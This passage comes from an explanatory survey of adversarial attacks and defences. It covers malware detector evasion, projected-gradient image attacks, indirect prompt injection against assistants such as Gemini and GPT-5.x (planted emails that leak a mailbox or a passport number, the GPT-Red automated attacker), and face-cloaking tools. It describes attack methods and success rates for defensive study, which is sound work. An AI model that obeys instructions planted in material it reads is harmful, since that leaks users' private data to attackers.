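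Other results suggest that detectors decay at very different rates. In *Moirae*, an Android detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 was 92% accurate on apps from 2017 but only 62% accurate on those from 2021. In *AsmRAG* (2026), a classifier built on EMBER, an earlier collection of Windows files, fell only from an F1 score of 0.948 to 0.905 over about 18 months. Kan and colleagues likewise found less drift in Windows and PDF malware than in Android malware. Moirae's own detector, which uses language models with no special training on malware, stayed between 87% and 92% accurate throughout. That result is encouraging but may overstate how well the detector lasts, because its language models probably learned from text written after 2021, which may have included descriptions of the malware in the test.

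Malware can be hard to detect for reasons other than age. Joyce and colleagues trained a classifier on a year of files and tested it on files from the following 12 weeks. It caught 94.5% of the malware when allowed to flag 1% of harmless files. It did much worse on the 6,315 malicious files that had once fooled every antivirus product. Given one malicious and one harmless file, it ranked the malicious one as more suspicious 99.7% of the time in the ordinary test, but 95.4% of the time when the malicious file was one of the 6,315, which is about fifteen times the error rate. Most of these evasive files came from the same period as the training data, so age can't explain the difference.

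It is less clear how much of the decay over time is due to evaders. Android itself changes, harmless apps use new functions, and new criminals write malware without studying any particular detector. As with the SpamAssassin releases, some of the decay would appear even without evaders. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) claims only that the drift is at least partly linked to evasion.

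### Why the altered file must still run

An attacker can change any pixel in a photo and still have a photo, but changing a program can break it. For example, malware may stop working if its author removes a permission that a detector might treat as a sign of malware. The adversarial example methods that Goodfellow and colleagues developed for images produce a list of changed feature values, and there may be no working program with those features. McFadden and colleagues call this the inverse mapping problem. They use four requirements from earlier research for a realistic attack: the attacker must be able to make the change, the malware must keep its harmful behaviour, the result must look plausible to someone who inspects it, and the change must survive any cleaning the detector does to the file before classifying it.

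The easiest way to meet these requirements is to add harmless material and leave the working parts alone, much as spammers padded their messages with ordinary words. This restricts the attacker, because evidence already in the file stays there.

The restriction protects detectors less than one might hope. McFadden and colleagues took code from harmless Android apps and built a fixed catalogue of additions that would leave malware working. They then used reinforcement learning, or trial-and-error training, to train an attacker program to choose which additions to make and when to submit the result. The program trained against a stand-in detector and then faced a different one, which returned only "malicious" or "harmless". Across 1,764 pairings of stand-in and target, 78.8% of the malware samples evaded detection within twenty submissions. When the additions were picked at random, 59.4% did,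 so much of the success came from the catalogue and the repeated attempts.

Running the trained attacker against the target detector also worked better than reusing the altered files that had fooled the stand-in, 43.3% of which got through. An antivirus company that learns to recognise such files is therefore dealing with only part of the problem, because the attacker can make new ones.

### Training the attacker and the detector together

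A company can build its own automated attacker to find weaknesses before anyone else does. *ShellForge* (Ding, 2026) applied this approach to webshells, scripts that an intruder leaves on a web server to keep control of it. One language model generated disguised webshells and a separate detector tried to catch them. In each round, the detector trained on the scripts it had missed, and the generator learned to make more like them. Ding also had another language model remove the harmful parts of those scripts but keep the disguise, and gave the results to the detector as examples of harmless code, since website owners often disguise their own code to stop people copying it.

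The detector's F1 score on the difficult scripts rose from 0.681 to 0.981 over six rounds. The harmless disguised scripts seem to have been important, since a version of the detector without them wrongly flagged 86% of harmless scripts that looked disguised, compared with 2% with them. The detector's score on an ordinary test set fell slightly, from 0.993 to 0.981.

These results are weaker evidence about new attacks than they look, because the difficult test scripts came from the training itself. Ding describes the harmless disguised scripts as held out from training, but there were 1,090 of them, exactly as many as in the set that the training produced. The generator got 93.9% of its scripts past the commercial products on VirusTotal, but those products had not trained on its output, so this shows only that its tricks were new to them. Before retraining, most of the learned detectors were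 about 55% accurate on the difficult scripts, while one commercial rule-based detector reached 85%. The learned detectors overtook it once they had trained on such scripts.

McFadden and colleagues came closer to testing an unseen attack. They hardened seven Android detectors over fifteen rounds with their trained attacker, a form of adversarial training, then gave two attackers full access to the hardened detectors. Their own attacker got 9.9% of malware samples through on average, and an older attack not used in the hardening got 16.3% through. When they hardened the detectors with the older attack instead, their trained attacker still got 62.4% through. They think hardening with the trained attacker worked better because it tried a wider variety of alterations. Success rates varied widely between some detectors, however, and the older attack still got 51% of samples past one of the seven.

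But both attackers chose from the same catalogue of additions. In a further test, McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors with only half of the catalogue and then gradually gave the attacker the rest. The attacker's success rate rose from 8.7% of samples to 91.3%. The detectors could handle almost any combination of the additions they had been trained on, but were almost useless against additions they had not seen. A criminal who finds a new way to alter a program is in the same position as that attacker.

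Hardening also has to continue as malware changes. McFadden and colleagues compared several ways of maintaining the detectors over three years, using an attacker that they had trained at the start and did not update:

| How they maintained the detectors | Average F1 score over three years | Share of malware that the attacker got through |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.27 | 99.9% |
| Monthly retraining on 400 newly labelled apps | 0.50 | 98.2% |
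| Adversarial training once, at the start | 0.30 | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training at the start, then ordinary monthly retraining | 0.48 | 19.4% |
| Monthly retraining that included attacked apps | 0.49 | 0.6% |

Ordinary retraining nearly doubled the F1 score but did almost nothing against the attacker, and it undid part of the earlier hardening. Including attacked apps every month gave nearly the best results for both F1 score and resistance to attack. The very low percentages would probably rise against an attacker who also kept learning, since attackers with full access to the hardened detectors did much better than 0.1%. Even the best F1 score, 0.50, is poor, and it depends on labelling 400 apps each month. *Trident* calls this expert labelling costly and slow, and it is still largely manual.

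### Malware that uses language models

In November 2025 Google described several malware families that contact a language model while they run. One of them, PROMPTFLUX, prompts Google's Gemini model to rewrite its source code, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that one version did this every hour. This goes further than the mutation engines of the 1990s, which mostly varied the unscrambling routine, because a language model can rewrite the whole program. But those engines were part of the virus, while PROMPTFLUX depends on an online service whose operator can cut it off. It was also unfinished when Google found it, and Help Net Security's *Google uncovers malware using LLMs to operate and evade detection* lists it as experimental. Another family, PROMPTSTEAL, was already in use by the Russian hacking group APT28. It uses a language model to generate the commands it needs to find and steal data.

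Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described attackers shifting towards industrial-scale use of generative models. *Cybersecurity Alarms Grow Louder*, a news article about Google's findings, reports that language models can help produce malware with a mutation engine much like the ones Nachenberg described. If that greatly shortens the weeks or months of work he mentioned, it removes the main burden that virus writers faced. But the malware must still unscramble itself and do something harmful, and emulation and behavioural detection rely on that.

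Criminals have also used AI to automate their testing. In June 2026 the security company Sophos reported that it had found a private laboratory where AI agents helped build malware and test it against EDR products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. According to Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026), the agents took ideas from security companies' published research, and Sophos connected the laboratory to an active ransomware group. The laboratory was a private alternative to testing on VirusTotal, but Sophos began investigating after one computer raised alerts about files in a test folder.

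Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Uses AI to Build EDR Evasion Tools* reports that people reviewed the laboratory's work at each turn and that the malware itself contained no AI. The agents produced nearly 80 modules and reported that almost all of them worked after some revision, but Sophos found that the recorded test results did not clearly support this.

Kovacs (2026) reports in *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* that Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, studied 405 malware samples with some link to AI and found that only 12 had reached computers in real use. The count leaves out any AI-written malware that the team could not recognise as such, which may be a lot. Lindsay Kaye, who leads threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, gave one reason it is hard to recognise in Help Net Security's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (2026).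 AI-written scripts often contain tidy comments that give them away, but compiling the code removes the comments. Kaye had not knowingly taken apart any malware written entirely by AI while at HUMAN Security. In advertising fraud, however, Kaye saw campaigns grow from tens of apps to hundreds, and many of the apps shared technical features that a detector could look for.

Some malware now carries text intended to mislead AI systems that inspect it. Google found such text in a family called FRUITSHELL, which criminals were already using. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) describes how Cisco's security research group, Talos, traced one example to an instructor who teaches people to simulate attacks. Within 12 months of the first confirmed use by criminals, the same trick had turned up in unrelated malware. Talos has released a free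 tool that searches information about files for such text and other traces of AI use, without running the files. Harmless programs have little reason to contain instructions for an AI scanner, so the trick probably makes malware easier to detect once defenders know about it, as "V1agra" did with spam.

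## Training a recogniser on automated attacks

Altering photos to evade a recogniser is easier than altering malware. With a copy of the network, an evader can calculate how changing each pixel would affect the network's error, then search for the allowed change that raises that error most.

Let $x$ be the image, $y$ its correct label, $f_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The evader wants the change $\delta$ that achieves

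$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the most that any one pixel value may move. The one-step attack by Goodfellow and colleagues gives a quick, rough answer. The standard method, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps:

1. Start from the original image, usually with a small random change to each pixel.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss, which shows for each pixel whether a brighter or a darker value would raise the loss.
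3. Move every pixel a small distance $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel is now more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

In symbols, each round is $x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x_t),y))\big)$, where $\Pi$ is the projection. (The name comes from methods that reduce a quantity. Here the evader is increasing one.)

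Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100 out of 255, and the attack can change it by at most 8, in steps of 2. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the brightness goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and the projection holds it there. But the best direction for one pixel depends on how the others have changed. If the gradient reverses after three steps, the brightness goes back down from 106 to 104, a correction that a single-step attack cannot make.

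Adversarial training puts this search inside the training of the model:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner part finds the worst allowed change for each training image. The outer part adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss on the altered images. In practice, the developer alternates between the two, attacking a small batch of images, updating the model slightly, then attacking the next batch using the updated model. With ten steps per attack, each update takes about eleven gradient calculations, compared with one in ordinary training.

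### Stored attacks and fresh ones

Computing the attacks once and training on stored copies takes much less computation than recomputing them throughout training. Spam filters do something similar when they retrain on last month's spam. However, a model can learn to resist the stored attacks and remain just as vulnerable to new ones.

Suppose a linear model scores four-pixel images, giving each pixel a weight of 1. An evader can lower the score by $4\epsilon$ by darkening every pixel by $\epsilon$. If the developer trains the model on images darkened this way, the weights could become 2, 2, −2 and −2. Darkening all four pixels would then have no effect on the score, but darkening the first two by $\epsilon$ and brightening the other two by $\epsilon$ would lower it by $8\epsilon$, twice as much as the original attack did.

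The developer can close this escape by recomputing the attack after every update. The worst change always lowers the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so training has to keep that sum small. That makes the model less sensitive to every change within the limit, including changes that no attack tried.

Training on automated attacks does not protect the model from changes outside the limit $\epsilon$. When $\epsilon$ is 8, the worst allowed change to an image moves the second model's score by 64, but a sticker that changes a single pixel by 100 moves it by 200.

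Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, draw the same lesson from the image research of the 2010s. Training on precomputed or weak attacks failed as soon as attackers adapted. Recomputing the attacks during training, which they credit to Madry and colleagues (2018) among others, gave meaningful robustness, but only against the kind of attack covered in training. Meanwhile, researchers kept breaking other published defences with variants of simple, known attacks.

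Progress has been slow even when the size of the attacker's changes is limited. The most studied test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photos in ten classes, and allows changes of up to 8 out of 255 to each pixel value, which most people would struggle to notice. By 2025 the best published models classified more than 90% of the unaltered photos correctly but still got roughly a quarter of the attacked ones wrong. On a similar collection with a hundred classes, they got more than half of the attacked photos wrong.

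A developer can also train a second model to produce the attacks, as both Ding and McFadden et al. did for malware. Training the attacker takes a lot of computation at the start, but it can then write a new attack in a few tries instead of searching from scratch. This method is most useful where gradients are little help, as with programs and text.

### Instructions hidden in text

Language models now read email, web pages and files on people's behalf. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's unread mail, and one message contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. If the assistant obeys, the message has worked as a prompt injection, which is text that gets a model to follow instructions it should ignore. An injection is direct when the person typing to the model tries to override its developer's rules, and indirect when it arrives in material the model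 reads while working. The text that FRUITSHELL carried for AI scanners was an indirect injection.

The model therefore has to recognise which words are instructions from its user and which are only material to work on. It cannot simply refuse to read anything suspicious. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that the planted text sits beside harmless information the model needs for the user's task, so a good defence ignores the planted text and still uses that information.

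Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, write the attacker's problem in much the same form as the image attack. In simplified notation, the attacker looks for the text $a$ that gives

$$\max_a\; \mathbb{E}_{u,d}\big[S(M(u,d,a))\big]$$

Here $u$ is the user's request, $d$ is the user's private data, $M$ is the model's response, and $S$ is 1 if the response does what the attacker wants and 0 otherwise. The attacker knows neither the request nor the data, so Shi and colleagues developed their attacks using invented requests and data.

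The main difference from the image formula is that there is no $\epsilon$. An attacker can plant any text, so developers have no well-defined set of allowed changes to train against. Gradients are also hard to use, because words can't change by small amounts as pixels can. Nasr and colleagues mention a gradient method that runs for 500 steps and queries the model 512 times at each step, for a total of 256,000 queries to find one string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Most recent attacks instead use another language model to write a candidate and revise it based on the target's response.

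Google DeepMind used several automated attacks to harden its Gemini models. Shi and colleagues generated many thousands of successful injections, paired them with responses in which the model ignored the injection and finished the user's task, and trained Gemini 2.5 on these pairs. They then replayed 1,799 prompts built from attacks on the older Gemini 2.0. These prompts succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

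But when they ran the attacks again from the start against Gemini 2.5, the results were much less encouraging. The table shows how often the planted text got the model to leak a passport number in test conversations:

| How the attacker tried to extract the data | Type of attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By email | Tree search over ordinary language | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| By email | Trained attacker writing ordinary language | 66.2% | 40.8% |
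| By email | Search over random-looking text | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| By calendar event | Tree search over ordinary language | 100% | 94.6% |
| By calendar event | Trained attacker writing ordinary language | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| By calendar event | Search over random-looking text | 98.6% | 0% |

The training nearly eliminated attacks made of random-looking text, even those delivered through the calendar, which the researchers had left out of training. Plain-language attacks remained a serious problem, especially through the calendar. Shi and colleagues wrote that without the new attacks they would have concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it was. These tests left out the other safeguards that surround Gemini in Google's products.

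### Twelve defences and an adaptive attacker

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences for language models, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Some defences changed the model's instructions, and others trained the model on attacks, added a separate detector or relied on a secret that the attacker was not supposed to know. For each defence, the team chose an attack that adapted to its target by proposing text, scoring the results and writing new attempts based on the best ones. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

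The defences trained on attacks did no better than the others. Meta-SecAlign, one of these defences, reportedly let through 2% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with planted instructions. An automated search allowed up to 800 queries per scenario succeeded against it in 96% of scenarios. Meta-SecAlign did make attacks a little harder, since the median successful search took 37 queries against it and 14 against an undefended version of the underlying model. Two other defences trained on attacks, StruQ and Circuit Breakers, failed every time.

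The researchers also measured how much knowing the defence helps an attacker. Their search beat a detector called MELON 76% of the time with no information about how it worked, and 95% of the time when they gave the attacker the MELON paper and code. He and colleagues note that "adaptive" can mean either knowing the defence or revising the attack after each attempt. The MELON result shows that an attacker can do fairly well by revising alone.

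The study is strong evidence that the earlier tests were too weak, but weaker evidence that training can't work, because the defences trained on attacks had learned from stored or narrow collections. The four-pixel example shows that this method is unreliable. The results also depended on the underlying model. On GPT-5 Mini, the same search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no added defence and 47% with one of the simplest defences. Nasr and colleagues expected a larger search budget to raise such figures. They also found that the detectors that resisted best interfered with ordinary tasks. One cut the share that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

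### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

By the end of 2025, OpenAI was running an automated version of the retraining loop. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model that tests injections against a simulated copy of OpenAI's web-browsing agent. When the attacker finds a new kind of successful attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent on it and releases that agent to users. The attacker has access to the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot see. OpenAI hoped this would keep it ahead of criminals, but still thought prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

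GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is a much larger attacker of the same kind. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report that training the attacker used as much computing power as some of the company's largest training runs of that stage. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it by self-play, in which an attacker and its opponents improve by competing.

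Each round starts with a task that the company already uses to train its models, such as researching a topic on the web or fixing code. The training program chooses one of several defender models to do the task. It also chooses a place where an outsider could plausibly have written something, such as the body of an email, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the defender to send out private data. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the response and revises the attack, as many times as its budget allows. Then it submits a final version.

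Automated checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing text that a real outsider could not reach, and GPT-Red gets no reward for those. If an attack passes the checks, the defender encounters it while doing its task. GPT-Red gets a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender gets one if it resists the attack and completes the user's task, so it gains nothing by refusing to do anything. Training then updates both models based on the results.

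The attacker's success rate rose and fell during training as it found a strategy, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on to another. In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues saved versions of both models along the way to test whether the attacker forgot old tricks as it learned new ones and the defender became vulnerable to them again. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender, so the attacker was building on what it had learned. Defenders trained against a learning attacker were also more robust than those trained against one that never changed.

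When trained against only one defender, the attacker often ended up repeating a few strategies. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses. Attacks that worked against one defender did not always work against the others, which suggests that the attacker was adapting its attacks to each defender.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, but it does not release GPT-Red itself. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a shorter account for the public, gives the main results. In a rebuilt version of a 2025 competition, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of direct attacks that succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks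 on Sol succeeded.

The training protected GPT-5.6 considerably less well on attacks and tasks unlike those it had trained on. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on the less effective half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the more effective half. They also kept some collections of tasks out of training, along with all software work in which a model acts on its own. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these attacks, depending on the test. The researchers chose the attacks to be hard, and some scoring errors kept any model from reaching 100%, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a criminal would succeed.

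There is also reason to expect the 0.05% to rise. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 to resist it. GPT-Red could revise its attacks during the tests, but it had not been trained further against the new model. McFadden and colleagues' malware attacker had the same limitation in their three-year test.

### What the attacker does not try

An attacker that succeeds more often does not necessarily produce better training data. A study by He and colleagues compared two trained attackers on a small open model. During training, one attacker succeeded 69% of the time and the other 33%. Yet the model adversarially trained on the more successful attacker's attacks was easier to break. The strongest of three unfamiliar attacks succeeded against it 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the other model.

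An automated attacker that is rewarded for success may learn to repeat whatever works. Thousands of rewordings of one trick may then teach the defender to resist only that trick. Existing methods try to prevent this by rewarding attacks that differ in wording, but an attacker can earn that reward by rephrasing the same idea. One team instead rewarded successful attacks that earlier strategies could not account for. Attacks that were revised after each attempt had success rates of 0% to 10% against models hardened this way. The experiment used only a few open models, so it is weaker evidence than its result suggests, though OpenAI found much the same repetition with a single defender.

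Narrow training can even do some harm. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites an experiment in which adding attacks clustered around two patterns to a model's training raised the success rate of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. The paper also reports that early versions of one model became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pasted in, after Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trained them to recognise injections in the output of tools.

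Automated searches can miss weaknesses too. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the testers restricted the attacker to one technique, the model withstood the attacker in only 36%. The general attacker could also have used that technique, but evidently did not use it enough.

Their own attacker therefore works through a published list of 34 techniques, divided into 132 variants, and tries each one, then refines those that fail. Against one open model, it found at least one successful attack for more than 90% of the techniques, while no rival method exceeded 65%. According to the work behind the list, the usual fixed test sets draw on only two to four of its six broad classes of technique.

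This makes attacks on language models harder to train against than changes to pixels. A developer can define the whole set of allowed pixel changes and search it, but for text must first list the kinds of attack. A trained attacker such as GPT-Red helps partly by adding to that list, which corresponds to the catalogue in the malware experiment, but nobody knows how much of the list is still missing.

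### People and automated attackers

OpenAI and the 12-defence study counted human success differently, and their results seem to contradict each other. OpenAI reported success rates of 84% for GPT-Red and 13% for people. In the 12-defence study, Nasr and colleagues found that people succeeded on all 29 scenarios they compared, while the automated search succeeded on 69%.

Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They counted a scenario as a human success if anybody beat it, which gave people a large advantage because the search had only one run at each scenario. If each of 100 people had a one-in-twenty chance of beating a scenario, there would be a 99.4% chance that at least one of them did. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the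 search.

Wallace and colleagues report an average attack success rate, so the 13% seems closer to how often a typical human attack worked than to whether anyone got through. Their automated attacker, GPT-Red, was also much stronger than the one Nasr and colleagues used. GPT-Red had trained specifically for this work, whereas Nasr and colleagues used an ordinary language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write and revise attacks. Without practice, GPT-5.5 did about as well as people in OpenAI's test. It did much better once it could practise against the target, so part of GPT-Red's lead came from practice.

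The scenarios and targets also differed. GPT-Red and the people in OpenAI's comparison attacked GPT-5.1, while many of the 29 scenarios had an added defence. So the results are compatible, since a trained attacker can beat a typical person by a wide margin and still miss something that one person in several hundred would find.

Wallace and colleagues make a similar point in a footnote, saying that their result does not make GPT-Red better than people in every respect, because people may think of situations or classes of attack that it never considered. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports a case that fits this. US government testers found two ordinary software flaws in ChatGPT Agent that at first looked impossible to exploit, combined them with an attack on the model, and took control about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business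 day. An attacker that can only edit one email or web page would not have found that route, although the testers did use ChatGPT Agent to help them look for it.

OpenAI also replayed the human attacks from the 2025 competition against GPT-5.6. After a person corrected one scoring error, the results showed that none had worked. This is a useful check that GPT-5.6 had absorbed those tricks, but the attacks were written for older models, so the result does not show how well the same people would do against GPT-5.6 now.

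### Other tests of GPT-5.6 and later models

Tests on known attacks no longer distinguish one OpenAI model from another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to the model's safety report, shows that every version listed from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.6 Sol resisted at least 99.8% of known injections in connected apps. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that, in a broader set of tests, indirect attacks had an average success rate of 3.77% against Sol and slightly lower rates against the cheaper Terra and Luna. TechRepublic added that the results still needed independent checking because they came from OpenAI's own tests.

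Two papers from September 2026 used other attackers against the same family. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained an attacker against a series of models ending with Terra. Before the last stage, the attacker succeeded on 6.1% of Terra scenarios within ten tries. After training against Terra itself, it succeeded on 45.0%. Sol was too expensive to train against, so the researchers ran the finished attacker on it, and it succeeded on 7.3% of scenarios, close to Terra's figure before the last stage. Sol may well be harder to attack than Terra, but this test does not show how often an attacker trained against Sol would succeed.

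In *Divide and Inject* (2026), 37.0% of attacks on Luna succeeded in email, 7.4% on the code-sharing site GitHub and none in the messaging app Slack. Against the older GPT-5.1, 66.7%, 44.4% and 37.0% succeeded. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only 27 cases for each application, so one or two more or fewer successes would shift the rates noticeably.

Results for GPT-5.6 thus range from nearly zero to almost half, depending on the test:

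| Attack | Model | What the percentage counts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known injections in connected apps (OpenAI) | Sol, August version | Attacks | About 0% |
| GPT-Red's direct attacks (OpenAI) | Sol | Attempts | 0.05% |
| Indirect attacks (TechRepublic, from OpenAI) | Sol | Attempts | 3.77% |
| Attacker trained on Terra (*Climbing the Hill*) | Sol | Scenarios, within ten tries | 7.3% |
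| Attacker trained on Terra (*Climbing the Hill*) | Terra | Scenarios, within ten tries | 45.0% |
| Attacks in email (*Divide and Inject*) | Luna | Cases | 37.0% |

Some of the spread in success rates comes from how each study counts success. An attacker who succeeds on 3.77% of attempts would succeed in about 32% of scenarios within ten tries if every try were independent and had the same odds. The odds aren't the same, because some scenarios are much easier than others, but a success rate per attempt always looks lower than one that allows several attempts.

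GPT-5.5 was trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red, but its measured resistance depends heavily on the test. *SecPO* (2026) ran an automated search of up to 800 tries on each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The search beat GPT-5.5 in 11.3% of them and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 90.0%. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested the same models on 1,024 web-browsing tasks with at most 64 tries each, and GPT-5.5 failed on 65.2%. The original injections, before the attacker began revising them, worked on 0.5% of the tasks. Most of the failures came from attacks that made the model give a false or planted answer, which worked 81.4% of the time. Attacks that needed the model to change something, such as a setting or a record, worked 28.5% of the time. A defence trained to detect dangerous actions may be less likely to catch an attack that only changes what the model tells its user.

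The seven models in the browsing test also shared weaknesses. In 28% of the tasks, the attacker eventually beat all seven, although it developed its attacks on each model separately. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had the lowest failure rate, at 30.7%.

Adversarial training also made a smaller open model more resistant to attack in the SecPO test. The undefended model failed in 81.3% of the 80 scenarios. It failed in 78.8% with Meta-SecAlign, the defence that Nasr and colleagues had broken, and in 8.8%, or seven scenarios, with the new training method. The average successful attack on the newly trained version cost about $35, compared with less than a dollar for the undefended one, though the $35 figure is rough because it averages only seven cases.

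OpenAI has continued this loop with its newer models. It reports testing GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden help) from every earlier period, and then against its newest automated attackers. It found Astra much more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Repeating the old attacks guards against losing old defences, as happened when SpamAssassin's developers removed old rules and old spam got through again.

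Attackers also benefit from better models. The strongest attacker in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which kept a database of strategies that had worked in earlier scenarios, and this helped it in later ones. A version of the attacker broke 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios with only 25 queries for each, while an existing automated attack broke 2. The paper concluded that "prompt injection is not solved".

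## Face recognition and the order of moves

An attacker who writes prompt injections can read the model's answer and try again, but a person who cloaks a photo with Fawkes can't alter the copy once a company has taken it from the web. The company can run new software on that copy for years.

### From photos to vectors

Most large face matchers work in two steps. A neural network called a feature extractor turns each photo into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Developers train it so that photos of the same person give vectors close together and photos of different people give vectors far apart. The system stores a vector and a name for every labelled photo it has collected. To identify a new photo, it computes that photo's vector and returns the name attached to the nearest stored one:

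$$\hat{y}=y_{k},\qquad k=\arg\min_i \lVert g(x)-g(x_i)\rVert_2$$

Here $g$ is the extractor, $x$ is the new photo, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the stored photos and their names.

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers, with Alice's ordinary photos near (1, 1) and Bob's near (4, 1). Alice runs her photos through Fawkes before posting them. They look the same to her friends, but the extractor now places them near (7, 6). Later, a street camera photographs her bare face, and the extractor places that photo at (1.2, 0.9). This is 7.7 from her stored photos and 2.8 from Bob's, so the system returns Bob's name.

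Fawkes finds the change with a search much like the one for adversarial examples, but the goal is to move the vector a long way rather than to raise a classification error. Shan and colleagues limited how far the photo could visibly differ from the original. The user doesn't know which extractor a company runs, so the tool computes the change using other extractors, known as surrogates, and relies on it transferring to the company's. LowKey, which a University of Maryland team released in January 2021, uses the same approach with a stronger attack.

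Shan and colleagues reported that Fawkes protected people more than 95% of the time, and more than 80% of the time when the recogniser also had some uncloaked photos. It succeeded every time against commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and Megvii, but that test used only 50 images, according to Heaven's *How to stop AI from recognizing your face in selfies* (MIT Technology Review, 2021). Fawkes also does not protect against a matcher built on photos from another source. The University of Chicago's computer science department (UChicago CS) gave the example of images that law enforcement has obtained legitimately.

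### A photo that has to beat future software

The usual test of such tools is what Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call a static game. The evader takes photos $X$ with correct names $Y$ and publishes altered copies $X_{adv}$ that look almost the same. The recogniser builds a matcher $f$ from $X_{adv}$ and $Y$. Somebody then takes an unaltered photo $x$ of the evader, and the evader wins if $f(x)$ is the wrong name.

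But companies keep collecting photos and rebuilding their matchers, so Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also defined a dynamic game played over many rounds. In round $i$, the evader publishes new photos altered with $\text{Attack}_i$, and the recogniser applies a training method $\text{train}_i$ to any of the photos it has collected so far. Both sides may change their methods between rounds, but the evader can't change old photos. A photo from round $j$ therefore protects its owner only if $\text{Attack}_j$ defeats $\text{train}_j$, $\text{train}_{j+1}$ and every later method, for as long as the face stays recognisable. The paper cites research in which photos of a person at 20 were enough to recognise the same person at 30.

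If a company had a 30% chance each year of finding a method that undoes a particular cloak, the cloak would have about a 3% chance of lasting ten years.

The company doesn't have to keep up with the newest cloaks either. If a new method can recognize people in every photo posted up to 2021, the company can build its matcher from those photos and ignore whatever the person posts afterwards. It could find such a method by studying the cloaking tool, or wait until face recognition improves for unrelated reasons. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested both approaches.

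### The tests on FaceScrub

The researchers used FaceScrub, a collection of more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. In each trial, they treated one celebrity as the evader. A cloaking tool altered 70% of that person's photos, which represented pictures posted online. The other 30% were left unaltered and represented later photos from a camera. The photos of the other 529 celebrities were also unaltered. The researchers averaged the results over 20 evaders.

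With a standard extractor, the matcher misidentified 55% to 77% of the evader's later photos, depending on the tool, compared with 8% of photos of unprotected celebrities.

The researchers then ran the tools on photos of 265 celebrities and trained the extractor on the originals and the altered copies under the same names. The extractor learned to give both versions similar vectors. It made no more mistakes on protected celebrities outside that group than on anyone else. *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, an ICLR Blogposts commentary on the research, reports an error rate of 5% to 8% for everybody. The extractor did as well on a separate collection of 150 celebrities not used in its training.

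Training on stored attacks did little to protect language models, because attackers could compute new ones. It works for face recognition because the attack is fixed once the photo is published. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues make this point when they distinguish their method from adversarial training, in which the attack changes along with the model.

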